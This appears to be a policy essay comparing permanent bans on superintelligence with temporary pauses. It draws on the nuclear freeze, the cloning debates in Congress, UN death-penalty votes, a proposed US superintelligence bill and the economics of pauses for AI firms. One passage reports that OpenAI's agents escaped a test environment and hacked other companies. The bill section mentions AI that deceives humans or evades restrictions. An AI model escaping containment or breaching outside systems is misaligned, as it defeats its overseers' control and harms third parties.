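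If some opponents of superintelligence hold a sacred value, offering them a share of AI's profits in exchange for a looser rule would probably harden their opposition. A public acknowledgement from developers that people have a right to refuse the technology might do more to win them over. A sacred value need not be religious or old. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as finding that such offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability. That sacred value was a right to possess a technology, so a campaign for a permanent ban might also provoke absolutists who claim a right to build superintelligence.

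These experiments are strong evidence about how people who are already committed respond to offers, but they are of little use for studying recruitment, because everyone in them already opposed the compromise. Ginges and colleagues randomised the deals but could not randomise who was an absolutist. None of the deals offered a temporary concession, such as a ten-year withdrawal, so the experiments cannot show whether the length of a commitment affects how strongly people feel about it.

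### Are bright lines easier to defend?

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer absolute rules that does not depend on moral outrage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that parties who cannot negotiate freely tend to settle on a solution that stands out to all of them, now called a focal point. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. Enemies could settle on using no gas without discussing it, whereas allowing some would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom.

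Supporters can remember "no superintelligence" and can tell when a politician retreats from it. A limit until 2036 on training runs above some amount of computing power is harder to fit on a placard. Opponents can also haggle over each number, for example by asking why the limit should last ten years rather than eight.

But soldiers can usually tell when someone has used gas, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A permanent ban needs no end date, but people could still dispute which systems it covers. A temporary limit on computing power has an arbitrary threshold, but inspectors could in principle measure whether a company had crossed it. The absolute demand is therefore easier to state and remember, while the temporary one may well be easier to police.

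An absolute norm can also take a long time to form. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald described how American leaders came to regard the use of nuclear weapons as almost unthinkable. In the early 1950s, senior officials in the Eisenhower administration wanted to treat them like any other weapon. Antinuclear campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons helped make that position unacceptable, and each war in which leaders held back strengthened the expectation that they would do so again.

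The stigma against using nuclear weapons grew while the nuclear powers were still building warheads and had no treaty among themselves that banned use outright. This suggests that people can come to treat something as forbidden before campaigners win a permanent prohibition. Limited agreements can contribute to a taboo as well as express one. But people had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas opponents of superintelligence are asking people to reject a technology whose worst effects remain hypothetical.

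### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Both countries would keep their existing arsenals. Forsberg presented the freeze as a first step towards reductions, and supporters did not have to agree on whether those reductions should end in abolition.

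The nuclear freeze proposal spread through churches, town meetings and city councils. On 12 June 1982 a crowd often estimated at up to a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze and disarmament. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze referendum that September with about 76% of the vote. Nine more states voted on the question in November. Eight approved it, including California with about 52%, and Arizona rejected it. National polls commonly found support of around 70% or more, but support dropped when pollsters described a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

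Congress was more hesitant. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a version acceptable to President Reagan. In May 1983, after the midterm elections, it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with an added amendment under which the freeze would lapse if the two countries did not agree on reductions within a reasonable period. In effect, supporters had to accept an end condition to get their majority. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate set a freeze proposal aside in October by 58 to 40. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost the 1984 presidential election in a landslide, and the movement soon shrank.

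The freeze campaign shows that a demand well short of abolition can mobilise enormous numbers of people. It is weaker evidence about duration, because the original call had no end date. "Freeze" was also a simple word, so Schelling's argument for a clear line may explain some of its appeal. This suggests that campaigners can have the advantages of simplicity without promising a permanent prohibition.

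An abolitionist might reply that politicians could support both the freeze and the MX in the same month because the freeze demanded so little. That is partly fair, but the resolution was also advisory. It urged the president to negotiate but did not cut any weapons programme, so members risked little by voting for it. A non-binding resolution for abolition would have had the same defect and would probably have won fewer votes.

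### Is opposition to AI a moral conviction?

If most opponents of AI already think in absolute terms, a permanent ban would suit them better than a pause. The most direct evidence comes from a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports four studies. The first examined American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in coverage of AI as in coverage of genetically modified food and vaccines. The second and third asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed the marks of a protected value: they said that better consequences would not change their minds, that the scale of use made no difference and that the rule against it should apply universally. An earlier version of the preprint found that most opponents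 disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses studied (AI art, AI companions and legal AI).

In the final study, the researchers brought back some participants 75 or 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. People whose earlier moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than a survey answer, because people who refused AI gave up its help. It doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the refusal, since those people may have differed in other ways. Avoiding a chatbot also takes much less effort than organising to ban one.

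Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School found much less absolutism about work. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, who rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, as Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes. When participants considered AI with its current abilities, the public supported automation in 30% of occupations. The share rose to 58% when they then considered AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Only 12% of occupations remained off-limits on moral grounds, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the economist Alvin Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a seven-point scale of moral repugnance, clergy scored 5.91 and file clerks 2.17.

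On this evidence, most resistance to AI at work fades as the technology improves. Opposition to superintelligence might not follow that pattern, because greater ability is what worries people about it. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat every objection to AI as a fixed principle. In the preprint, too, outright opponents were a minority for every use.

None of these questions were about superintelligence, so they don't show how many of the 30% of Americans who want it never built object on principle. In the same poll, Transformer reported, a majority called extinction and loss of control "a very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. That reason is about consequences, so people who accept it might drop their opposition if the danger disappeared. But the preprint found that people with moral objections usually justify them in practical terms. This also complicates the results of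 *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which sorted participants' written explanations into cost-benefit and rule-based reasoning, because someone may give a cost-benefit reason for a position that no cost or benefit would change. Asking people whether proof of safety would change their minds is a more direct test, though they can be wrong about that too.

### What an absolute demand costs a campaign

An absolute demand excludes people who fear superintelligence but would accept a safe version. The AI Policy Institute found that some voters reject even a temporary ban when offered the milder option of mandatory standards. A campaign often needs these people to turn a large minority into a majority, but it cannot identify them by their broader values. *Conditional Values* (2026) grouped people by their views on matters such as fairness, moral order and the legitimacy of institutions, leaving out their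 views on AI, and found both supporters and critics of the technology in every group. A moral message that appeals to one critic may therefore fail to persuade another, even if both would support a pause.

Absolutism also makes compromise harder within a coalition. According to the review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people with strong moral convictions tend to see them as objective facts that apply to everyone, and resist weighing their costs and benefits. Atran and Axelrod likewise observed in *Reframing Sacred Values* that differences over sacred values tend to make political disputes much harder to resolve.

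The wording of a temporary bill could affect its support a good deal. Someone who wants superintelligence never to be built can support a ten-year prohibition that leaves open what happens afterwards. She may refuse to support a bill that expressly authorises superintelligence once a regulator approves it, because she would be consenting in advance, even though the two bills would have the same effect for the first ten years.

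Permanence also makes arguments over definitions more bitter. If a ten-year limit accidentally covers a useful medical system, its developer can wait for the limit to expire. Under a permanent ban the developer needs a new law, so it has more reason to fight over the definition at the start. Campaigners could narrow the ban to reduce this resistance, but every exemption makes it less clear what the ban covers.

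### Does permanence itself do the mobilising?

Moral conviction seems to make people more politically active. In surveys around two American presidential elections, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Christopher Bauman (2008) found that people who saw their political preferences as moral convictions were more likely to vote or intend to vote. But moral conviction doesn't depend on wanting a permanent ban. Someone can support a pause because she thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, while a supporter of a permanent ban may simply have calculated that the risks will always exceed the benefits.

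People can hold a moral objection absolutely even when it includes a condition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions "without human control". A person can hold that view absolutely and still accept a machine that a human controls. A prohibition on superintelligence until it is proven safe also includes a condition, so it could probably draw on moral conviction too.

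None of these studies compares a permanent prohibition with a temporary one while keeping the moral argument the same, so they do not show that the word "permanent" mobilises more people. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents chose between policies with varying features. Citizens generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public to private governance and international to national rules. These results do not address how long restrictions should last.

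A split-ballot experiment could separate the effect of a ban's length from the effect of the argument for it. Each appeal would call for either a permanent ban or a temporary pause, and would argue either that building superintelligence is wrong or that it is too risky. Researchers would then record whether each person gave money or contacted a legislator. If the moral appeals did better whatever the length of the ban, campaigners could ask for a pause without mobilising many fewer people.

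A permanent ban would have to motivate its supporters much more strongly to make up for having fewer of them. Suppose that a permanent ban mobilises only the 30% who want superintelligence never built, while a conditional one can also draw on the 34% who would wait for proof of safety. The permanent ban would bring out more people only if its supporters were more than 64/30, or about 2.1, times as likely to act as supporters of the conditional one. Committed people might be twice as active as everyone else, but many of them would presumably turn out for a conditional ban too. To justify demanding a permanent ban on these grounds, campaigners would have to show that the word "permanent" makes the same people more active.

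## What happens when a legislature is offered both a ban and a moratorium?

Legislators who lack the votes for a permanent ban sometimes propose a temporary one, hoping to win over colleagues who object to permanence. US senators tried this with human cloning in 2002 and failed. In 2007, the United Nations passed a call for a moratorium on executions after earlier resolutions against the death penalty had failed, although the switch to a moratorium probably deserves less of the credit than it usually gets. Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill includes both a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

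### Human cloning in Congress, 2001–2003

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, people expected that this would soon be possible in humans. A doctor could place a cloned embryo in a womb to produce a child (reproductive cloning), or a researcher could take stem cells from it, which destroys it (research cloning). Almost nobody in Congress defended reproductive cloning, but members disagreed about research cloning. Opponents of abortion regarded it as creating human life in order to destroy it, while patients' groups hoped it would lead to treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes.

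On 31 July 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to permanently ban human cloning, for both reproduction and research, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. It had first rejected, by 249 to 178, a substitute that would have left research cloning legal.

In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored a ban like the House's. Arlen Specter, Dianne Feinstein, Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy backed a rival bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning. Neither side could get the 60 votes, out of 100, usually needed to end debate and force a vote.

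Supporters of the full ban then asked for less. In late 2001, after a Massachusetts company announced that it had cloned human embryos, the Republican leader Trent Lott proposed a six-month moratorium on cloning. He put it in the same amendment as an energy plan that would have opened an Arctic wildlife refuge to oil drilling. The Senate voted 94 to 1 against ending debate on the amendment, but because it combined the two issues, the vote shows very little about what senators thought of the moratorium. In June 2002 Brownback, who was still short of votes for his ban, offered a two-year moratorium on all human cloning. The Senate never adopted it.

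A month later the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had created, published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*. All 17 members who took a position wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Ten of them also recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning, while the other seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. The majority argued that four years would allow a fuller public debate and give scientists time to learn more from animal studies.

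Within the council, the moratorium brought together members who would have preferred a permanent ban on research cloning and others who hadn't made up their minds. But the support of ten out of 17 members is 59%, which would have fallen just short in the Senate, and the council's recommendation did not produce the missing votes there. The House passed its ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again failed to act.

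The moratorium failed mainly because the two sides disagreed about which kind of cloning to stop, and a time limit didn't settle that. Brownback's two-year moratorium would have halted the same experiments as his permanent ban. For senators who thought those experiments might save lives, a two-year halt was less harmful than a permanent ban but still harmful. They also had good reason to expect the moratorium's supporters to ask for an extension, since many of those supporters openly wanted a permanent ban.

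Supporters of research cloning had little need to compromise. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law stopped private laboratories from cloning embryos, so the research would stay legal if the Senate did nothing. Only supporters of a ban needed a new law, so they were the only side to offer concessions on how long the ban would last.

Both sides could have passed a ban on reproductive cloning alone, which nearly everyone supported. But opponents of research cloning objected that such a law would let scientists create cloned embryos and then make it a crime to let the embryos develop. They refused to ban reproductive cloning without also banning research cloning, and the United States still has no federal statute against either practice.

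### The death penalty at the United Nations

Opponents of the death penalty had more success in the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution in 2007. The drafts that failed there in the 1990s also mentioned a moratorium, although they are often remembered as calls for abolition and the 2007 resolution as a milder request.

Italy led the first attempt, in 1994, with a draft that encouraged governments to consider suspending executions. Singapore led the opposition and proposed an amendment affirming each state's right to choose its own criminal penalties. The amendment passed in committee by 71 votes to 65, with 21 abstentions. The amended draft then failed by 44 votes to 36, with 74 abstentions. At least 29 of the 65 states that opposed the amendment therefore did not vote for the amended draft. In 1999 the European Union proposed a moratorium "with a view to" abolition, but gave up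 when opponents prepared similar amendments.

The 2007 resolution, worded much like the 1999 draft, called on states that still had the death penalty to establish a moratorium on executions with a view to abolition. The General Assembly adopted it on 18 December by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it. Soon afterwards, 58 states put their objections on record, arguing that there was no international consensus for abolition.

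If the request barely changed between 1999 and 2007, it can't be the main reason for the different result. Many more countries had abolished the death penalty by then, and the sponsors had recruited partners from every region, so it was harder for opponents to dismiss the text as a European project. The sponsors had also prepared for hostile amendments and defeated all of them. Later votes followed the same trend. In December 2024 a similar resolution passed by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions, even though opponents had by then added a sovereignty clause like the one that sank the 1994 draft.

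The moratorium probably did help with governments that still had the death penalty in law but no longer used it. Russia and Algeria had stopped executing people in the 1990s, and both voted in favour in 2007. They could endorse a moratorium without changing anything, whereas a demand for immediate abolition would have required them to amend their laws.

General Assembly resolutions on the death penalty are recommendations, and they pass by a simple majority of the states voting yes or no. States that went on executing prisoners could vote against a resolution and ignore it. An American statute that stopped companies from training AI models would bind even the companies that objected to it, and their Senate allies would need only 41 votes to block it.

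### What the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Between those dates, they narrowed the definition of superintelligence. Their first summary had included systems that matched people, but in their second press release, available as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". A separate test covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test while being worse than people at most things.

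The pause would apply to a much larger group of systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers systems that developers train with at least 10^25 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that might pose systemic risks. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in

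10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Outside estimates put even GPT-4 above that level, so the pause would affect every leading American developer from the first day.

Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

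This end condition creates some odd incentives. Delaying the new department would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have a reason to want it running quickly, whereas industries often try to delay or weaken a new regulator. Opponents of AI could extend the pause by holding up the department's budget or nominees. A president who disliked the law could try to end the pause early by appointing a small staff and issuing brief rules.

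Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a third limit that its title doesn't mention. Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

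Opponents have concentrated on this part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the forbidden traits, and that the sponsors say so. The press release partly supports this objection, saying that AI models can already get round restrictions, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If a court took the list of precursors literally, the permanent part of the bill could cover existing products. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* argues that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, so much would depend on how the department interpreted the list.

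Tom's Guide reports that some company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. That is twice the maximum in the House's cloning bill, and the sponsors compare it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the company and cancelling its charter.

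### Who supports the bill, and what its critics object to

The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Sanders's office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or pause work if their systems became too dangerous to operate. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. A majority of likely voters approved of its combined ban and pause when Data for Progress described them. After the midterm elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for the same measures: a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

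Some people who share the sponsors' concerns about AI have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. On the day the bill was introduced, Ro Khanna, a prominent progressive Democrat, responded by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause unless other countries agreed to one too.

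Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected specifically to permanence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) accepted that the world might need a temporary pause, perhaps for a number of years, until people had better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its designers intend. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But he opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He also noted that Sanders, the bill's author, had promoted it on X by asking only for its temporary half, an "immediate global PAUSE", which Marcus found acceptable.

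### What the midterms changed

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The Senate bill, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so unless the outgoing members pass these bills, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress opens in January 2027.

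Before the election, Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats took control. The party will now choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so the sponsors have a much better chance of getting hearings. Passing the bill is still difficult, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate and Landes doubts that all Democrats would support 20-year prison sentences. President Trump, who has said he will encourage superintelligence, could also veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

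Voters in some places also decided on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Landes reports that about 45 such measures appeared on ballots and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These results may encourage members of Congress to regulate data centres, but they are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because none of these voters were asked about one.

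### Other bills in Congress

Sanders had proposed a halt to data-centre construction six months before his superintelligence bill. The moratorium would cover upgrades to AI data centres as well as new construction, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. He presented it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. They wanted to allow time for strong federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described the proposal as "laying down a marker on the populist left".

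Jobs are part of the case for that bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes AI executives and other billionaires at length on the jobs AI might eliminate. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a federal testing programme that lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in 2025. It would require testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that it would also apply to developers who publish their models openly. Although the programme would be temporary,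 the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework within 360 days of enactment. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

| Proposal | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Only if Congress repeals it |
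| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | When a new department is staffed and has set rules |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | When Congress passes a law on AI safety |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | Release of untested systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | After seven years, unless Congress renews it |

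The data-centre moratorium could easily last longer than its name suggests, because only a new act of Congress would end it. A deadlocked Congress would leave it in place, much as it would a permanent ban. The Sanders–Casar pause could end without another vote, so members who want a short halt should prefer it, even though it covers more of the industry's present work.

Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill combines bipartisan sponsorship with an expiry date, but it would also require much less than the others, so its bipartisan support doesn't show that the expiry date attracted anyone. Interest in regulation does cross party lines. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

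### When does a time limit win votes?

Suppose a legislator thinks a halt brings a benefit *b* and a harm *c* in each year it lasts. Over *T* years its net value is *T*(*b* − *c*). Shortening the halt brings this value closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. A legislator who opposes a permanent ban because the harm exceeds the benefit every year will also oppose a two-year halt, only less strongly. Supporters of research cloning were in roughly this position in 2002.

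A time limit can change someone's vote when the balance of a pause's benefits and harms shifts over time. Marcus seems to think the first few years of a pause would be very valuable because regulators and researchers could catch up, but that once they had, further delay would mostly postpone useful technology. Someone worried about China might also accept a halt shorter than the American lead but reject a longer one.

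The Sanders–Casar pause isn't well designed for that second group, because it ends when a department is ready and nobody can promise them that it will be shorter than the lead. A maximum length written into the bill would answer their objection better than the word "temporary" does. It wouldn't address the objection of critics like those at Reason, who complain that the bill covers too much.

In 2025, a shorter time limit failed to save an AI proposal in Congress. Republicans had proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. When senators objected, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. That moratorium would have restricted regulators instead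 of developers, but as in the cloning negotiation, shortening it did not satisfy people who objected to what it covered.

Sanders and Casar could also repeat the other mistake of the cloning debate, which was to make the more widely supported prohibition depend on the disputed one. As with reproductive cloning, few people would lose anything immediately if Congress banned superintelligence. Frontier AI is closer to research cloning, because laboratories are already working on it and many people expect to benefit. The parallel is imperfect, since several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and hardly anyone reputable was trying to clone babies. Still, some members of Congress might support a narrowly defined ban on superintelligence but reject an immediate halt to every large training run, while others, like Marcus, would accept a pause but not a permanent ban. A bill that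 contains both gives each group a reason to vote against it.

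## Which limit do AI companies and investors resist more?

AI companies would lose more from a permanent ban than from a pause, but a twenty-year pause would cost them nearly as much. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies endorsed a short slowdown in AI development, but none of those companies appears to have accepted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has done most to promote the slowdown, opposes even a pause.

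### What each limit costs a company

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make, and they count distant profits for less than early ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit of $110 next year is worth $100 today. Suppose that a pause delays every profit from superintelligence by T years and changes nothing else. If the discount rate is r, the present value of those profits falls by the fraction

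1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T.

At 10%, a two-year pause removes about 17% of the value and a twenty-year pause about 85%. A permanent ban removes all of it.

| Length of halt | Loss at a 5% rate | Loss at a 10% rate | Loss at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| Two years | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| Ten years | 39% | 61% | 84% |
| Twenty years | 62% | 85% | 97% |
| Permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

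Anthropic's junior debt yields around 8.5%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders because they are repaid last in a bankruptcy, so 10% is probably a little low for them. The higher the return investors want, the smaller the difference to them between a long pause and a ban. An investor who wants 20% a year would lose 84% of the value in a ten-year pause, and so has little reason to see it as a compromise. Even at 10%, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 would cost investors about 74% of the value.

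Conditional prohibitions and permanent bans can both end at unpredictable times. If a limit has the same chance p of ending each year and the discount rate is r, the expected share of value lost is r / (r + p). At a discount rate of 10%, a conditional prohibition with a 10% chance of ending each year costs half the value. A ban that Congress had a 2% chance of repealing each year would cost 0.10 / 0.12, or about 83%, slightly less than a guaranteed twenty-year pause. A company should therefore care more about its chances of getting the limit lifted soon than about whether the limit is called permanent.

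### Lost leads, fixed costs and permitted AI

The calculation assumes that the same company will earn the profits after the pause, but it could lose its lead by then. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If a pause froze the strongest models while weaker ones went on improving, cheap substitutes could match Anthropic's main product, Claude, within months. Customers would have nothing newer to switch to, which would protect some of Anthropic's sales but probably not its prices.

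Companies also have bills to pay during a pause. Anthropic, which published its prospectus for selling shares to the public on 26 October 2026, has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Yeni Safak puts it at nearly 13 years, using the pace of early 2026, but sales were growing fast. Anthropic's customers pay mostly according to how much they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

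A short pause still looks survivable for Anthropic, which had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that put Anthropic's cloud contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the reserves alone would cover the contracts for two to three years. Smaller developers may have much less in reserve, and the same pause could bankrupt some of them.

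Profits from AI that remains legal reduce the cost of either limit, and they can make a pause more costly than a permanent ban. Suppose a company must choose between a permanent ban on superintelligence alone and a two-year pause on all new frontier models. On the simple assumptions above, the pause costs at most about 17% of the company's value, while the ban costs whatever share of its value depends on superintelligence. If that share is below 17%, the company should prefer the ban. This is probably true of businesses that only use AI. It probably isn't true of Anthropic, because thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan depends on AI that builds better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid AI that builds better AI as well as superintelligence.

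### What companies have said about slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but it did not propose using that option yet. Buntz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company had recently raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares.

The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). Signatories included OpenAI's chief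 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

OpenAI was one of two companies to endorse the letter. Its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI offered to help the US government and other laboratories build mechanisms for this. The letter does not specify when a slowdown should start or how long it should last, so it could be signed both by people who expect to build superintelligence and by people who would rather nobody did.

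OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He thought the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

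In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. By the earlier calculation, a delay that long reduces the value of superintelligence by between 9% and 17%.

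The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, so the plan is milder than even a temporary pause.

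Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported the call. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

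On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported that Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a global ban on using AI to make biological weapons. AI companies can evidently accept some outright bans, at least on uses they don't expect to profit from.

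In a second essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology offers great benefits, and developers can make it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safely. He also argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

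Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replied that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei and Lifland both want more time for safety research, but they disagree about how much time is needed. If Lifland is right, the cheap slowdown that companies have endorsed is too short, and a long enough one would cost investors most of what a ban would.

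Amodei's promise to stop if he changes his mind seems to be the closest any leading developer has come to accepting a permanent ban. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who backed the Sanders–Casar bill did so as individuals.

### What Anthropic told investors

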